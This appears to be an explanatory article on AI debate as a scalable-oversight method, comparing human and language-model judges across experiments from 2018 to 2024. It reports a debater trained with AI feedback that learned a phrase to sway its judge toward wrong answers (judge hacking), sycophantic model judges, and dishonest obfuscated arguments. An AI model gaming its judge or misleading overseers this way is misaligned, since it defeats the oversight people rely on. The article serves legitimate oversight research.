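# Language-model judges in place of human judges in AI debate experiments

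## The question about human judges that debate raised

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their human supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the arguments and picks an answer. The method is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways a weaker supervisor can give accurate feedback to a stronger AI system. Debate's inventors intended the judge to be a person, and in 2019 its proponents asked social scientists to find out whether people judge debates well enough. From late 2023, many experimenters used a weaker language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write text) as the judge, sometimes alongside people and often without them.

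### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, addresses a difficulty with training AI on human judgement. A person who cannot make a simulated robot do a backflip can still recognise a good one, and that is enough to train the robot. But an AI's answer to a question can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but the person then has to decide whether it is real, and may need to hear the first system's reply, and perhaps a reply to that. The paper proposes debate as a set of rules for this exchange.

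Both debaters see the question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and declares a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to attack the other's mistakes. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs did. In this version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie.

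Truth affects the reward only through the judge's verdict, so it isn't obvious why honest debaters should win. Irving and colleagues based their case on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a liar faces an equally able opponent who gains by exposing the lie, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues hoped this would be true at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither debater could gain by changing strategy alone. They also said that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

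*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Red says Alaska and Blue says Bali, which sounds warmer. Red answers that Bali is out because the passport won't arrive in time. Blue replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Red has no further reply and loses.

The exchange left out the heat in Bali, the length of the flight, jet lag and the price. Each of these objections would start another line of argument, with its own replies and counter-replies, and together they form a tree too large for anyone to read. But a skilled Red would have chosen the objection most likely to succeed. If that one fails, the others would probably have failed too, so a single path through the tree is evidence about the rest of it. This inference depends on good players, because if Red loses by overlooking the decisive objection,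 the loss isn't evidence that Bali is a good choice.

Irving and colleagues expressed the same idea mathematically. They modeled the judge as a procedure H that can check only easy statements, in time that grows as a fixed power of the statement's length. Alone, the judge can answer a question q only by computing H(q). With one adviser who supplies evidence x, the judge can answer questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which means that some evidence passes the check. With an opponent who replies y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that some statement passes the check whatever the opponent replies. Each further turn adds another quantifier (∃ or ∀). When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

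For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many prime numbers there are below 2^100. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which takes about a hundred rounds. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way and test whether that last number is prime, while checking the whole range directly would take far too long.

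The judge in this theorem is limited but makes no mistakes. In *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute interview from two weeks after the 2019 article appeared, Irving called human flaws the most important reason for concern. He said that toy arguments show debate works with a "limited but reliable judge", but that finding out whether it works with a human one would largely depend on trying it.

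The only experiment in the 2018 paper could not answer that question because its judge was an image classifier, not a person. The classifier saw only six pixels of each image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest and a lying debater each declared a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, it sided with the honest one on 88.9 percent of the images. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), called the result preliminary and said that judges should eventually be humans, or models trained from a sparse sample of human judgements, "rather than ML models that metaphorically represent humans."

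The proposal did allow for one kind of model judge. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected to train models to predict what a human judge would decide, then measure the fit by showing the same debates to both. Such a model has authority because it reproduces human verdicts, a basis that an ordinary language model lacks when an experimenter simply instructs it to act as judge.

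### A threshold that people may or may not reach

Irving and Askell argue that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. If a judge will set aside a bias once somebody points it out, or can check facts but does not know where to look, an honest debater can supply what is missing and help the judge reach a better verdict than they could have alone. But if a judge enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed and discounts evidence against it, debaters who train against that judge will learn to feed the prejudice to win, and the result is worse than a direct answer would have been. A more recent name for this failure is judge hacking, which means that a trained debater wins through the judge's errors rather than through better answers.

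Under the threshold model, debate works for judges above some level of ability and fails below it. Irving and Askell called this model only an intuition and listed ways it could go wrong. The range of ability between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

Nobody knew whether people judge well enough for debate to work. Irving and colleagues had already named two grounds for doubt. The first was belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. A debate follows a single path, so a debater may have to rely on a premise that both AI systems accept and the judge does not. The second was comprehension. In a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one inference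 whose logic a lay judge can check without understanding the terms in it. It was unclear whether people could do this well, or whether a debater could slip a hidden flaw past them. People can reason about almost anything, but they also reason badly in well-documented ways. Irving and Askell concluded that only experiments could show which would matter more.

A person's average error rate would not answer the question either. Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, made this point in 2025 in the institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Even if people answer nearly all ordinary questions correctly, trained debaters may steer the dispute towards questions that people get wrong. A judge who errs once in a hundred everyday cases could then err far more often in those debates. Irving wanted assumptions about human error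 that experiments could verify.

### Replacing the debaters and keeping the judge

In 2019 AI systems could not debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell did not want to wait until they could, so they proposed that people play the debaters, with another person as judge. This resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person does the work of a machine that does not exist yet, except that here everyone would know about the substitution. The experiment no longer involved machine learning, so it suited psychologists, economists or political scientists. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) announced that the company would hire social scientists to work on it full time.

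The proposal had people stand in for the AI debaters, whose abilities were going to change anyway, and kept the human judge, whose abilities were in doubt. Later experiments with model judges used AI debaters and no human judge. Irving and Askell chose to study human judges because they expected findings about human judgement to stay useful even if other training methods overtook debate: "The algorithms may change; humans will not."

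Irving and Askell wanted experiments to answer the question, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" This is hard to test because debaters picked at random might lose when they lied only because they were poor liars, and practice could reverse the result. An experimenter therefore has to train or select strong debaters before measuring the judge, and even then cannot rule out a better lying strategy that nobody found. A result in favor of honesty is thus always somewhat provisional, and harder to believe than a clear failure. Irving and Askell's main fear was that an experiment would appear to succeed when it had not.

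Irving and Askell listed nine requirements for a good task. The experimenters must know the true answer so they can score the verdicts, but the false answer must be plausible to someone who does not know. The debaters must know more than the judge. A full proof of the answer must not fit within the length limit, or one side could just write it out. The judge also needs some facts to check: if only the debaters saw a coin land, arguing over heads or tails will not help the judge. There must be no "tells", such as tone of voice or the extra time a liar takes to invent details, because an AI system would not give itself away like that. They also wanted plenty of data and, where possible, realistic subjects and known human biases. Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet, and Irving and Askell doubted that any single experiment could meet them all.

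Irving and Askell's informal trials show how easily a detail can spoil the test. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and a single pixel from each. The honest side usually won, but a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easy when describing a real picture and hard when making one up. In another trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert could not see this and never corrected it. In a second expert debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge, including several who only read the transcript, picked the truthful side. Irving and Askell offered that transcript as an example, not as data.

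They then put seven questions to social scientists:

1. How skilled are people as judges by default, if someone picks them at random and gives them no training?
2. Can experimenters tell good judges from bad ones, ideally by a method that does not require knowing the right answers?
3. Does judging ability in one domain transfer to others? Debate is ultimately for questions that nobody can check independently, so ability that stays within one subject would be little comfort.
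4. Can practice, feedback or formal training make people better judges?
5. Which types of question do people answer well? Some biases shrink, for instance, when a problem speaks of frequencies instead of probabilities.
6. Would restrictions on what debaters may say make debates easier to judge? Calm factual statements might help, though Irving and Askell allowed that emotional ones could turn out better.
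7. Do teams of judges do better than individuals, and how should they work together?

Majority voting is a simple example of the threshold idea. If three judges make independent errors, their majority will be right about 65 percent of the time when each judge is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 35 percent of the time when each is right 40 percent of the time. Adding judges helps much less if they share biases, because their errors are then no longer independent.

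Most of the list is about making judges better, and Irving and Askell took encouragement from forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, year after year, and brief training improved forecasters in general. Irving and Askell hoped a similar effort would produce "superjudges".

The questions remain open. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda for outside funding, lists problems it credits to the 2019 article, including how to weight judges by their confidence, pool their verdicts and let them discuss a case first. It still calls for people to act out a procedure that models cannot yet carry out. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment, planned for 400 participants, to test whether anchoring, jargon, fallacies and wordiness shift people's verdicts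 on AI debates.

### What later experiments measure

Any such experiment needs a judge who knows less than the debaters. The simplest way to get one is a hidden-text task, in which only the debaters can read the source text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments, and short quotations that the system marked as genuine. Because the stories were invented, general knowledge was almost no help. The design follows a 2018 suggestion by Irving and colleagues that, until AI systems can think better than their judges, experiments should use debaters who know more than the judges instead.

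A hidden text gives debaters a narrow kind of advantage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (LLM is short for large language model), pointed out that future systems will probably also surpass people in mathematics, logic and creativity. They added tasks with a capability gap, meaning that the debaters are stronger models than the judge but see the same material. Experimenters know exactly what a judge lacks when they hide a text, but they have to infer a capability gap from something like general test scores.

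Researchers test whether debate helped by comparing the judge's accuracy with an unaided baseline, the judge's accuracy when answering with no debater or adviser. With two answers to choose from, guessing gives 50 percent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used this baseline to check whether a model judge had already seen the material in training. The baseline matters more when no text is hidden from the judge. A judge who has not read the story has little accuracy to lose by listening to a debate, but a judge given a science question may already know the answer, and a clever debater can talk the judge out of it.

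The other usual comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. One adviser argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. The adviser defends the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser scores 50 percent. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common technique in which human ratings of a model's outputs supply its reward. When a model's verdicts supply the reward instead, the technique is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. If human raters cannot tell true from false, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful. Kenton and colleagues conceded that consultancy is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat, because real advisers aren't assigned the wrong answer half the time.

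They therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would itself choose, and open debate, in which one debater does the same. A different danger in these versions is that the judge simply agrees. If an adviser is right nine times in ten, a judge who always agrees will score 90 percent but catch none of the errors, so the key measure is how often the judge disagrees when the adviser is wrong.

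Khan and colleagues also measured persuasiveness, which is how often a debater wins the judge's verdict, regardless of which answer is true. Because some answers are easier to defend, they had debaters swap sides and averaged the results. Training debaters on verdicts rewards persuasiveness. Experimenters can therefore study Irving and Askell's question about the winning strategy by measuring whether the judge's accuracy rises or falls as debaters become more persuasive.

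All of these measures can be taken with either a person or a model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues described their model judges as "stand-ins for human judges". By 2026, the definition of debate had widened to include model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues described the judge as "either a human or a weaker model".

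## Human-judged debates up to 2023 and the first model judges

OpenAI had called for human experiments, and it began running them in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one of them wrong, in front of a judge who did not understand it.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

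The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of concepts. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The team had also tried hidden-text tasks, but settled on physics because the judge would have to cope with unfamiliar and confusing ideas, a difficulty the team thought debate had to overcome.

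At first the debaters exchanged statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and to compare their accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush. The team switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

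The team then dropped the statistical comparison and set a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, because honesty ought to have a clear and systematic advantage. From then on, the team looked for ways debates failed and changed the rules to prevent them. Its findings are therefore mostly descriptions of failures and provide little information about how accurate people are on average.

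In many of the early failures, dishonest debaters evaded questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or replying with questions of their own. They also gained an advantage by setting the terms of the discussion. A debater could break the problem down misleadingly and then make a series of true claims.

To stop this, the team made each round of a debate about a single disputed claim from the previous one, so that the judge would end up deciding a very narrow question. Debaters had 250 characters for each argument, and dishonest ones now exploited ambiguous wording. In one debate, an iceberg with air trapped inside it floated in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, and the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase,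 but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning answered the latest objection, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the switch reliably.

The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the disputed statement. The copy has no record of the later objection, so it cannot pick whichever meaning avoids that objection. If it answers that only the ice counts, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to overflow. If it answers that the air counts too, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Nobody can copy a human debater, so one version of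 the rules for people had them replay the debate from the earlier round whenever an answer seemed to have shifted.

Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples. They also proved that, with perfect play, it expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is thought to be larger, and proofs of its answers can be exponentially long.

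Errors that nobody could find were a harder problem. Barnes encountered one while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was sure that, with no energy loss, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to imply that water would squirt farther from one pipe, and she could not find the flaw in that argument.

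Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called such cases obfuscated arguments and described how to construct them. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to defend almost anything. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of containing the mistake. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the two situations look alike to the judge.

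As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied, and they had no fix. They concluded that debate might be able to verify only arguments small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. A more careful judge, human or model, would not remove this weakness, because it does not come from bias or inattention.

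### Short debates on reading questions

Researchers at New York University (NYU) turned to questions whose answers were easier to establish. They used QuALITY ("Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), Pang and colleagues' dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories. The question writers had read the whole passage. Other readers then tried to answer, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to search the passage. In the hard part of the dataset, most readers with the 45-second limit chose a wrong answer. Those with unlimited time also marked which wrong answer was the most tempting. The dataset thus met several of Irving and Askell's requirements for a good task.

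For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the passage. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents when a judge accepted an argument for a right answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the passage and any accompanying quotations or arguments. They judged some questions with the passage alone, some with the passage and quotations, and some with the arguments as well.

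The quotations improved the workers' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both the hurried and the unhurried readers. On these, the workers were right 68.0 percent of the time with the passage alone, 73.3 percent with the quotations, and 71.7 percent with quotations and arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading.

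One possible reason was that the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the other's mistakes. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by having writers add a reply to each argument. The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 after a trial, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, and the bonuses rewarded them for doing so when unsure.

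The replies made no significant difference. When the incentive to abstain was weak, judges who read the arguments and replies were right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for judges who saw only the passage and quotations. When the incentive was stronger, judges abstained more often, and the figures were 64.7 and 66.7 percent. Bad writing does not seem to explain the result, since team members who reread a sample rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that most replies addressed the opposing argument.

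These results count against short debates, but they are weaker evidence against debate in general. The quotations in the comparison condition came from the same writers who had argued for the answers, so the judges already had part of what a debate provides. The judges could also search the passage themselves and pay little attention to the writers. Another reason, suggested later by Michael and colleagues, is that a writer who knows the exchange will end after one reply has less to fear from lying than a debater who may have to keep defending the lie.

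### Long debates on hidden stories

Michael and colleagues, also at NYU, used a hidden-text task in which the judge decided when to end the debate. They chose hard QuALITY questions, excluding any that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story, and each debate set the right answer against the most tempting wrong one.

Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

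Each debate began with the judge estimating how likely each answer was. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and took turns from there. A turn could have up to 750 characters, including at most 250 characters of quotation. Between rounds the judge could ask questions before giving a new estimate and deciding whether to continue. The judge saw the debaters' latest turns only when both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write. In consultancy, the single adviser had twice the space per turn, which kept the amount of text per round the same.

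Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they decided, but they competed on a leaderboard. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the debate. Before that deduction, a judge who gave the right answer 50 percent scored −1, one who gave it 90 percent scored about −0.15, and one who gave it 10 percent scored about −3.3. This rule heavily penalized confident mistakes, and judges did best on average by reporting their true beliefs.

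Between February and August 2023 the team collected 413 sessions, of which 154 were debates between people and 96 were consultancies with a human adviser. Judges were right in 84 percent of the debates and 74 percent of the consultancies. The team estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5 percent, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and they revealed only 3.5 percent of the story.

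The advantage over consultancy is only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). It may also have been widened by the team's decision to introduce consultancy only in June, after participants had practiced debate for months. The judges behind the 84 percent figure learned the right answer after every session and met to discuss what had gone wrong, and most had experience of competitive debating. People without that preparation might do much worse. Even within this group accuracy varied, and the better half of the judges were right in at least 90 percent of human debates.

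### Why the judges erred

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and marked the causes, often more than one per session. Each format had only about 25 such sessions, so the percentages are rough.

In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38 percent, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest side, and in 29 percent the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition the judge held. A third of the mistakes came from judges ending the debate too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters could not answer their final reasoning. Rhetoric and style misled judges in only 8 percent. In consultancy, the main problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which happened in 52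 percent of the mistakes.

Some of these errors look easy to reduce. For example, the rules could require another round whenever a judge changes their mind. Overconfidence may be harder to fix. When judges of human debates said they were at least 95 percent certain, they were right 88 percent of the time. Obfuscated arguments, the problem that had stopped the OpenAI team, caused little difficulty, perhaps because a quotation from a story, unlike a step in a physics argument, can settle a dispute.

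The experiment did not test belief bias, one of the reasons given in 2018 for doubting human judges, because the story was invented and the judges started with no strong opinions about it.

### GPT-4 in the debaters' place

In July 2023 the team added debaters that ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that could read a whole story at once and argue for either answer. The judges were still human, and they were right in 78 percent of 87 debates and 80 percent of 76 consultancies, so debate had no advantage.

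GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. Judges rated it well below the human debaters at engaging with the opponent's arguments. As an adviser, it rarely deceived judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74 percent when it defended the right one. Dishonest human advisers deceived the judge 40 percent of the time.

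The judges' scores were worse than their accuracy suggests. A judge who rated the two answers equally likely at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. Judges averaged −1.20 in debates between copies of GPT-4 and −0.89 in debates between people.

Michael and colleagues saw an encouraging trend in these numbers. Judges were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 in debate (84 versus 78 percent) but less accurate in consultancy (74 versus 80 percent). This pattern would be expected if debate rewards skill in arguing for the truth and consultancy rewards skill in deception. However, neither difference was statistically significant. Humans and GPT-4 also differed in more than skill, because developers had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may explain why it lied so badly.

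### The first trained model judge

Michael and colleagues at NYU wanted to use a model judge eventually. They proposed collecting verdicts from skilled people on a wide range of questions, training a model on those verdicts, and then training AI debaters against that model while people kept checking it in new subjects. This was close to the 2018 plan for a model that predicts human verdicts. The team also warned that a model might answer from memory instead of from the debate, since the QuALITY stories are freely available online and were probably in GPT-4's training data.

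NYU and the AI company Anthropic shared a research agenda on debate. Samuel Bowman, who worked at both, described it in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* as "human-moderated AI-AI debate". But the written agenda allowed a language model to judge in some cases, and Anthropic's first results came from debates judged only by a language model. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) asked whether researchers could use models at the level of Claude 2, Anthropic's model of that year, to study methods such as debate.

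The task was QuALITY with the passage hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote one statement without seeing the other's, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. The format was close to the single-turn one that had not helped people at NYU, except that they could look at the passage.

Radhakrishnan then trained the debater by reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The reward depended on how much more confident the judge was in the debater's assigned answer than in the other. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, was trained at the same time on the correct answers to 1,586 questions. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A model given only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67 percent, so the arguments' contribution grew from roughly 6 percentage points to nearly 11.

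The model reached 67 percent without any debate. Some of this may have come from memory, as the NYU team had feared, and some from general knowledge, because the questions were not confined to fiction. One published example concerns an article on how an American president might conceal an affair.

Training made the debater more persuasive, but Radhakrishnan found no strong sign that judges became more accurate as debaters became stronger. In early runs, before the judge was also trained, the debater learned a phrase that swayed the judge. It began its case for the wrong answer by granting that the other answer might seem correct at first glance. This early instance of judge hacking stopped once the judge was trained alongside the debater, though Radhakrishnan expected that researchers would have to keep watching for such hacking.

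Unlike the judge that the NYU team had proposed, this one learned from correct answers rather than human verdicts, so its 77.7 percent is not an estimate of what a person would decide. The correct answers were available because people had already read the passages, but nobody would have them for the questions on which developers would most want to use debate. Radhakrishnan suggested testing whether the skill carries over by training a judge on tasks with known answers, then stopping its training and checking whether it remains reliable while debaters practice on a new task. The proposed next steps also included experiments with human judges.

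### What human judges cost

At first, the main obstacle to using human judges was time rather than money. In the single-turn study, a Mechanical Turk worker received 15 cents per judgement plus 40 cents if it was right, or about 41 cents on average for a worker who was right 65 percent of the time. But those were 90-second judgements, and a judge who reads closely, asks questions and learns from mistakes needs far more time, as do the people who organize the work. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from their first trials to final results, which they attributed to the complexity of the design, the engineering and the logistics.

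Khan and colleagues, who worked on QuALITY debates at about the same time as Radhakrishnan, recruited 30 human judges and kept 21. Including the judges' training, they collected 6,476 judgements over five weeks of preparation and four weeks of testing, which took more than a thousand hours. Questions were also limited. People remember a story after judging a debate about it, so each story could be used only once, and only 200 questions were left for the human experiments after filtering. A model judge keeps no memory from one debate to the next, so the team could reuse the same questions with 20 versions of the debaters. They could also have the model judge each debate twice, with the debaters' order reversed, to cancel out any preference for the first debater.

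Training raises the demand for verdicts much further, because the debater needs one for every practice debate. Michael and colleagues had planned to use a model that had learned from people to supply them, while Radhakrishnan used one that had learned from an answer key. The NYU team had meanwhile released its human-judged debates, which GPT-4 later judged as well. Khan and colleagues collected both human and model verdicts themselves to test whether their findings with model judges would hold for people.

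## The same debates judged by people and by models

In a study released in February 2024, Khan and colleagues gave human judges and model judges the same questions, argued by the same AI debaters, so the two kinds of judge can be compared directly.

### How the debates ran

Khan and colleagues used a task similar to that of Michael and colleagues. The judge could not see the science-fiction story, taken from QuALITY, and had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly but fewer than half of the hurried readers had.

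Each debate had three rounds, in which the debaters made an opening case, criticized the opponent's case, and then answered the criticism. In each round both debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each. As in the earlier study, a program labeled genuine quotations as verified. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell.

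In one debate, the question was what a girl called Teena does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she goes on a hike with her neighbor Eddie. In the right answer they look for radioactive ore and eat lunch, and in the wrong one he teaches her about isotopes on the way. The dishonest debater quoted a genuine passage in which Eddie explains isotopes. The honest debater replied that this conversation happened at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking for the explanation. The human judge assigned the right answer a probability of 85 percent. A single adviser, with no opponent, could have made either answer look well supported.

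The team made the debaters more persuasive with best-of-16 sampling. The debater wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model that, like the judge, had not seen the story estimated how likely each was to convince a judge. Only the highest-scoring version entered the debate. In the main experiment GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote the arguments, chose among them and served as the main model judge. This judge was therefore as capable as the debaters, and its only disadvantage was not having seen the story.

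In consultancy, the single adviser could write 300 words per turn, so the judge read at most 900 words in either procedure. The team ran consultancy for both the right and the wrong answer and averaged the results.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

The study started with 30 human judges, all fluent English speakers paid $35 an hour. A recruiting platform had vetted them for general reasoning. They spent the first week practicing on easier questions about magazine articles and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week, they judged hard questions without learning the answers. The team then dropped the quarter whose verdicts agreed least with the other judges' and anyone who wrote poor explanations, which left 21.

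The team ignored accuracy at this stage because people supervising a system that knows more than they do would have no answer key. When the researchers checked afterwards, ranking the judges by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This is encouraging for Irving and Askell's question of how to identify good judges without knowing the right answers. But agreement can only identify good judges when most of the group is right, and it would favor the wrong people if most of the group shared a mistake.

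In the main test, the judges worked through 47 questions without feedback and gave 953 judgements in total. They read finished transcripts for some judgements and could question the debaters or the adviser between rounds for others. In the finished consultancy transcripts, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions.

### Equal gains over one baseline, unequal over the other

The table gives the accuracy that Khan and colleagues reported, with GPT-4-Turbo as the model judge.

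| | Human judges | Model judge | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided baseline | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | 12 points |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over the unaided baseline for both human and model judges. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for the model, so debate's advantage over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for the model. An experimenter who used only the model judge would have predicted the human gain over the baseline exactly, but would have expected more than twice the advantage over consultancy that people actually got.

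Debate lowered the error rate by 28 percentage points for both human and model judges, but it eliminated a larger share of the humans' errors. The human error rate fell from 40 to 12 percent, a reduction of 70 percent, while the model's fell from 52 to 24 percent, a reduction of 54 percent. After debate, the model's error rate was twice that of the humans.

The model judge scored 54 percent in consultancy, close to the 50 percent it would have scored by accepting every adviser's answer. Khan and colleagues suspected sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever the adviser claims. The judge's accuracy in consultancy improved when they allowed more rounds, perhaps because asking more questions made it less deferential.

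People were harder to mislead than models, and when they were misled, it was usually for a different reason. In 74 percent of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, they had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the decisive passage. They had accepted the argument of an adviser who offered no plausible evidence in only 14 percent. One adviser had to argue that a newcomer, Haron Gorka, was living in a town under a false name, when he was really a visitor from another star. The adviser quoted several residents who had never heard of him. The judge asked whether he might be an interstellar visitor, but the adviser never quoted the line about centuries of travel between star systems. A judge in that position cannot tell whether the adviser is withholding evidence or has none.

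The human unaided baseline came from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, so the 28-point human gain partly reflects a difference in difficulty between the two sets. The evidence that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy is stronger. The difference was statistically significant both when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and, more narrowly, when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). The model's figures are based on only 47 questions, which by a rough calculation gives each a standard error of six or seven points, so the exact match at 28 points is partly luck. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate again beat consultancy with every model judge the team tried.

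Debate helped weaker judge models less. Dan Valentine, who ran the study's human experiments, wrote in a forum discussion that debate helped Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, only slightly, and that he saw no clear effect for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

People did better than the models of late 2023 in every condition, which Khan and colleagues described as "suggesting limitations of current LLMs for automated scalable oversight." Results from those models underestimated how accurate people would be and overestimated how much debate would improve on consultancy.

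The human judges also had little room to improve. In the original QuALITY data, people who read the whole text answered 89 percent of the hard questions correctly, one point more than the judges who read only a debate. The ceiling for human judges is probably higher than 89 percent, because the team kept only questions that all readers without a time limit got right. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5 percent when it could read the story, and debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between its unaided score and that figure.

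The researchers read every debate in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67 percent of them, the honest debater had picked poor quotations, and in 25 percent the judge had misread the debate or overlooked evidence. In one story, Paul says he has come to Earth to find a source of meat, while the narrator says he is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. The dishonest debater attributed the narrator's line to Paul. The honest debater denied this but kept repeating Paul's own line, and never quoted the surrounding exchange that shows who is speaking. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55 percent confidence. The team concluded from cases like this that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did.

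### Measuring persuasiveness

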